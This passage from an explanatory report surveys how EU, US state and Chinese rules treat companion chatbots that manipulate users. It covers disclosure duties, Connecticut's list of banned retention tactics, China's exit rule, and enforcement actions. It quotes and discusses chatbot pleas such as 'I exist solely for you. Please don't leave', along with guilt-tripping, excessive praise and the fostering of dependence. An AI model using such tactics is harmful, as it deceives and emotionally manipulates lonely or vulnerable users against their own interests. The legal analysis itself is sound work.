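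Google's two models scored about twice as high as OpenAI's. Models of different sizes or ages from the same company scored fairly close together, so Singh and colleagues think training choices matter more than a model's size. If so, the companies with the highest scores could lower them by training their models differently.

Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for under-18s is the most drastic of these measures, but it protects only the teenagers the company can identify as minors. It also takes a source of comfort away from some of them, and a fair test of the ban would have to find out what they turned to instead.

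## What do laws and regulators require?

Character.AI barred teenagers from open-ended chat in late 2025, although no law required it to. Legislators in several places have since passed rules for companion chatbots, but most either require companies to disclose that a chatbot is a machine or protect children.

To see what that leaves out, suppose the woman whose mother is ill uses a companion app and knows that it is software. One night she types that she is going to bed, and it answers, "I exist solely for you. Please don't leave." The line is a shortened version of one that De Freitas and colleagues tested in their farewell experiment. Whether it is lawful depends on where she lives and, in some places, on her age. These are the main rules, in the order in which they take effect:

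| Law | Who is covered | What triggers a duty or ban | Highest penalty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Anyone who supplies or uses an AI system in the EU | Manipulation or exploitation likely to cause significant harm | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | 2 February 2025 |
| New York's companion law | Operators of AI companions | The start of a chat, every three hours of use, and signs of suicidal thoughts | $15,000 a day | 5 November 2025 |
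| California's SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | A chatbot that could pass for human, a user known to be a minor, and talk of suicide | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | 1 January 2026 |
| China's interim measures | Providers of lasting emotional interaction to the public in China | Offering the service, signs of dependence, two hours of use, and a request to leave | 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) and suspension of the service | 15 July 2026 |
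| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Providers of AI systems that interact directly with people | Any interaction, unless it is obvious that the system is AI | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | 2 August 2026 |
| Connecticut's SB 5 | Operators of AI companions | A chatbot that could pass for human, a user who may be a minor, and signs of suicide, self-harm or violence | $5,000 per wilful violation | 1 January 2027 |

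### Manipulation under EU law

Article 5 of the AI Act contains two bans that could apply to a chatbot. The first covers manipulation, and the woman's companion would break it only if all of these were true:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. Their aim or effect is to distort her behaviour by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision.
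3. She takes a decision that she would not otherwise have taken.
4. That decision causes significant harm to her or someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

The plea might meet the first condition. The companion's claim to exist solely for her is false if the company rents the same model to a million other people, and the company may have written the line to make her feel guilty. The second condition is doubtful, because she knows she is talking to a chatbot and that it is asking her to stay. In the Harvard experiment, a similar plea kept people in the chat about 26 seconds longer on average, so some of them presumably stayed when they would otherwise have left. But losing half a minute of sleep is not significant harm, so one such message is almost certainly lawful under Article 5.

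A year of such messages to someone who has stopped sleeping or given up her treatment could fall under the ban. The ban covers effects as well as aims, so the company would not need to have intended the harm. But if nobody planned the technique, the company could argue that it was not used "purposefully".

The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the bans, but do not bind the courts. According to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the guidelines exempt "lawful persuasion", which is likely when a system operates transparently, helps people give free and informed consent, and complies with other laws. An open guilt trip is hard to classify under this standard, as it is under the philosophers' hidden-influence test.

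Article 5's second ban covers only systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation. Loneliness is not listed. A person with severe depression might count as disabled, and an isolated pensioner might qualify by age, but an investigator would still have to show significant harm.

Article 50 requires providers to design their systems so that people learn they are dealing with an AI no later than the first interaction, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). The duty also applies to companies outside the EU that offer their chatbots there. The Commission presents it partly as a defence against manipulation, but disclosure does not help the woman, who already knew she was talking to an AI.

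*Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), which the European consumer organisation BEUC produced with the university Sciences Po, tested Replika, Character.AI and Snapchat's My AI. It found EU law promising in theory but of limited practical use against designs that cause dependency.

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 may fit the plea better than the AI Act does. It bans aggressive selling, including undue influence that significantly impairs a consumer's freedom of choice. Its blacklist forbids traders from telling a customer that the trader's job or livelihood will be in jeopardy unless the customer buys, which plays on pity in much the same way as "I exist solely for you". The directive applies only to decisions such as buying, paying or cancelling, so the company would face more legal risk if the plea appeared when she tried to end her subscription. The plea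 might be covered even at bedtime, because the Commission's 2021 guidance counts continuing to use a service, for example by scrolling through a feed, as such a decision. No court appears to have tested this argument in a case about a chatbot.

### Four American states

The New York State Senate's text of the companion law defines an AI companion as a system that remembers earlier conversations, asks unprompted questions about the user's emotions, and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters. Because the text joins these features with "and", the law may not cover a general assistant that only answers what people ask.

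New York's law on AI companions requires operators to tell users that they are "not communicating with a human" at the start of a conversation (once a day is enough) and then at least every three hours. Operators must also have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. According to Mondaq's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*, only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and the fines go to a suicide prevention fund.

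Few users will see the second notice. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, participants used the chatbot for about five minutes a day, and even a heavy user who spreads two hours over an evening would not reach the limit. The woman will have seen her notice by bedtime, and the plea that follows is lawful.

California's definition is broader. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), the text of SB 243, defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs". The law exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical help, but conversations with a general assistant can move beyond those purposes, as when the father who wanted to plan the week's meals ended up discussing his marriage. A general assistant could therefore well be a companion chatbot in California, even if its maker doesn't call it one.

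An operator must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would be misled, and must publish a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. Every three hours, it must also remind users it knows to be minors to take a break. As introduced, the bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps to prevent chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do. Legislators dropped that part, and the remaining duties do not forbid the plea.

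California lets injured users sue, but New York and Connecticut do not. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* points out that this could lead to large claims. A user would still have to show a violation and an injury.

Connecticut's law comes closest of any state's to banning chatbots from pleading with users to stay. *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) requires operators to take measures against "any manipulative technique that is intended to extend interaction" with a minor, and it lists eight. The fourth is simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when the user shows a wish to end the conversation, use the app less or delete the account. Others include excessive praise, building a romantic bond, encouraging secrecy from parents, and asking for purchases to keep the relationship going.

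That describes the plea almost exactly. From January 2027, an operator that knows or has reason to believe a user is under 18 will break the law if it has not taken proper measures to stop its companion from sending that user the plea. The ban stops applying when the user turns 18. The Harvard experiments don't support drawing the line there, because the people whom the manipulative farewells kept talking were all adults.

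Connecticut gives adults some protection. A companion may not claim to be human, and if users could mistake it for one, the operator must provide a notice that is always visible or repeats every three hours. Since October 2026, companies that sell AI subscriptions must also disclose beforehand whether they may limit or remove features. Such a warning would have helped Replika's customers before the changes of 2020 and 2023, though it would not have made the loss less painful.

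Utah does restrict influence on adults, but only in a narrow field. Its 2025 law requires mental health chatbots to label advertisements and forbids companies from using what a user has typed to decide which products to advertise, unless the product is the chatbot itself. A therapy chatbot there could not use the woman's exhaustion to sell her another company's sleep course. The law would probably not cover a general assistant that noticed the same exhaustion.

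Starting in January 2027, Washington and Oregon will ban some manipulative chatbot tactics aimed at minors. In June 2026, New York's legislature sent Governor Kathy Hochul a bill with some of the country's strictest limits on chatbots for children, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026).

### China's rule against dependence

China's interim measures treat emotional dependence as a harm in itself, for users of any age. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) summarises them article by article. The measures cover services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of talking to provide continuing emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, work assistants and educational tools that do not provide such interaction. The law firm thinks the measures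 are unlikely to reach providers based abroad.

Article 8 forbids companies from pandering to users so much that users become dependent and their real relationships suffer. It also forbids using emotional manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests. Article 10 forbids companies from making it a goal of the service to replace social contact or control users' psychology.

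City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese translation of the full text of China's rules, shows that Article 19 requires a service to stop promptly when a user asks to leave by clicking, speaking or typing a keyword. The company may not hinder the exit by continuing the conversation. The chatbot's plea to stay is therefore probably unlawful in China, whatever the user's age. A company could argue that "I'm going to bed" is a remark and not a request to log out, but that would defeat the purpose of letting people leave by typing. Unlike Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, Article 19 does not require proof that the user was harmed, or even that the user stayed.

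Where no other law sets a punishment, officials first issue a warning and order the company to fix the problem. If it refuses or the case is serious, they can fine it up to 100,000 yuan, or up to 200,000 if someone's life or health has been harmed. These fines are small, with the highest worth about two days of fines in New York. Officials can also suspend the service, and app stores must check a companion app's safety filings before listing it. Companies probably worry more about these measures than about the fines.

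Xin (辛, 2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, compares the draft of these measures with the laws of New York and California. Xin argues that American law treats AI as a neutral tool and lets users decide how far a relationship with it should go, intervening only in extreme cases such as suicide, while Chinese law treats users as vulnerable and tries to shape the relationship itself. The contrast is fair for adults, but less so for children, since Connecticut now regulates minors' relationships with chatbots in some detail.

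Companies may respond to such rules by removing whole features. According to Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line*, Doubao and Qwen, China's two largest consumer AI apps, gave ten days' notice and shut down user-created personas on the day the measures took effect. Some of those personas imitated dead relatives. ByteDance, which makes Doubao, directed users to its companion app Maoxiang, and smaller apps carried on. Just Security also notes that the safety assessment has no separate category for emotional dependence, the harm the measures were written to prevent.

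### What regulators have done so far

Regulators have mostly relied on older laws about privacy and consumer protection. Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the maker of Replika, €5 million in April 2025. It found that the company had lacked a proper legal basis for processing users' data and had no real way to check their ages when the authority intervened in February 2023. The authority did not rule on whether Replika manipulated anyone.

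Campaigners have asked the US Federal Trade Commission to rule on that question. In January 2025 the Tech Justice Law Project, the Young People's Alliance and Encode complained to the commission that Replika used deceptive marketing and a design that encouraged emotional dependence. That June, a coalition led by the Consumer Federation of America complained about personas on Character.AI and Meta's platform that posed as therapists.

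In September 2025 the commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they test companion chatbots and limit harm to children and teenagers. The commission uses such orders to gather information, without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. Nearly a year later, the inquiry had produced no rule, settlement or enforcement action, according to Just Security.

The commission could in principle act to protect adults too, because federal law bans unfair practices as well as deceptive ones. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. The plea probably isn't unfair by this test, since the woman can avoid injury by closing the app. A company that sent such pleas for months to users it knew were desperate would have a weaker defence.

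State attorneys general have been more active. In August 2025 Texas began investigating whether Meta and Character.AI had misleadingly marketed chatbots as mental health tools. That December, attorneys general from 42 states and territories warned 13 companies, including OpenAI, Luka and Character.AI, that sycophantic and delusional replies might already break state laws. Unusually, their letter covered adults as well as children. In January 2026 Kentucky sued Character.AI under its consumer protection law, alleging that the company preyed on children.

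### Selling the conversations

Futurism reported that Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its users' conversations were then among the assets a buyer might acquire. In November, TechSpot reported that 42 attorneys general had moved to block the sale of those conversations.

Such chats can be intimate, but American bankruptcy law gives customers' personal data extra protection only if the company's privacy policy promised not to pass it on. Otherwise the company can sell the data with the rest of the business, subject to the court's approval and other privacy laws.

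In early December, Character.AI announced that a buyer had won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. The service will keep running and users' data will go to the buyer, except for the accounts and data of under-18s, which the company says it will not transfer. Adults again get less protection than children, although what they told their companions may be just as private. China's measures would generally require the user's clear consent before a company shared such conversations with a third party.

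### Objections to stricter rules

Extending Connecticut's list to adults would be the obvious way for the United States to ban chatbots from begging users to stay, but the Constitution might not allow it. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to children because games are protected speech. A companion chatbot's pleas might be protected too, since the companion may be a character in a story the user has chosen. The settlement in the case over Sewell Setzer's death left open whether chatbot output is protected speech.

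Supporters of regulation can reply that governments already restrict misleading advertising and require factual labels, and that a company trying to keep a customer is doing business. This argument is strong for regulating a chatbot's plea when a user tries to cancel, and for a rule like China's Article 19, which would apply whether the reply was cheerful or tearful. It is weaker for a ban on "excessively praising" someone, because a court would have to decide how much praise is too much. China's example is also a reason to be careful about giving officials broad powers over what chatbots say, since the article that forbids encouraging dependence also forbids content that offends against "socialist core values".

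Companies also complain, with some justification, that they can't tell what counts as manipulation. Just Security considers the Chinese phrase for sustained emotional interaction unclear, and thinks the hardest cases are writing assistants and study aids that users gradually start to confide in. Dong and Wang (董 and 汪, 2026) recommend defining such services with a general rule and a list of examples. They would also consider people's mental state when deciding who is vulnerable, which would cover distressed adults an age limit would miss.

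A list like Connecticut's gives companies clearer instructions, but it can be too narrow or too broad. The most effective line in the Harvard experiment, "Before you go, I want to say one more thing", expresses no distress, so the clause that covers the plea would not apply. Another clause, on statements designed to discourage breaks, might apply if an investigator could prove that was the line's purpose. The New York bill is too broad. The State Senate's text would stop companions from asking minors unprompted questions about their emotions. That could prohibit a chatbot from asking a worried 16-year-old how she is coping with her mother's illness, even though the question might be kind.

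One objection to bans is that they take company away from people who have little of it. Governor Gavin Newsom of California raised a related concern in October 2025 when he vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill on children's use of companion chatbots, because he feared it could amount to a total ban for minors. Some Chinese users mourned their personas when the large apps removed them, as Replika users had before. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo warn that repeatedly reminding isolated people that a chatbot isn't human might also hurt them.

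This is a strong argument against closing companion services, especially at ten days' notice. But the Chinese measures did not order companies to shut down adults' companions, and Article 6 even encourages companionship services for the elderly. The companies chose the cheapest, or at least the safest, way to comply. If a law only required chatbots to let users leave when they say goodbye, the woman could still talk to hers again the next evening.
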